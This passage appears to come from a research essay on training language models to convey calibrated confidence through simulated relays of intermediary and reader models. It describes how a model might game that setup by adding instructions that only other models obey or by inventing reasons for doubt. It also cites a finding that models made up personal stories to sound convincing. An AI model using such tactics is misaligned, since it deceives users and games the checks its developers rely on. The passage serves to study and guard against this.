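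Simulated intermediaries create similar risks. The model might learn to add "keep this caveat when shortening", which another model may obey but a person would delete. It might also invent specific reasons for doubt, if those survive better than "probably". Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that models often made answers more convincing with invented personal stories, such as a memory of seeing a film in the theater. Training would need to check the reasons given for doubt as well as the claims.

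Developers could use several models as intermediaries and readers, and keep some out of training to reveal phrasing that works on only a few of them. They would have to repeat the human relay test during training to detect phrasing that works on models but not on people. If results keep improving with simulated readers but get worse with human readers, training should stop.

A team that can't retrain its model could use the same loop to choose between drafts. It would generate several versions of an answer, run each through simulated relays, and show the user the one that leaves the simulated final reader's belief closest to the model's own confidence estimate. The team would have to rely on that estimate because nobody yet knows the right answer to a live question. If the estimate is wrong, choosing drafts this way will convey the wrong confidence more reliably.
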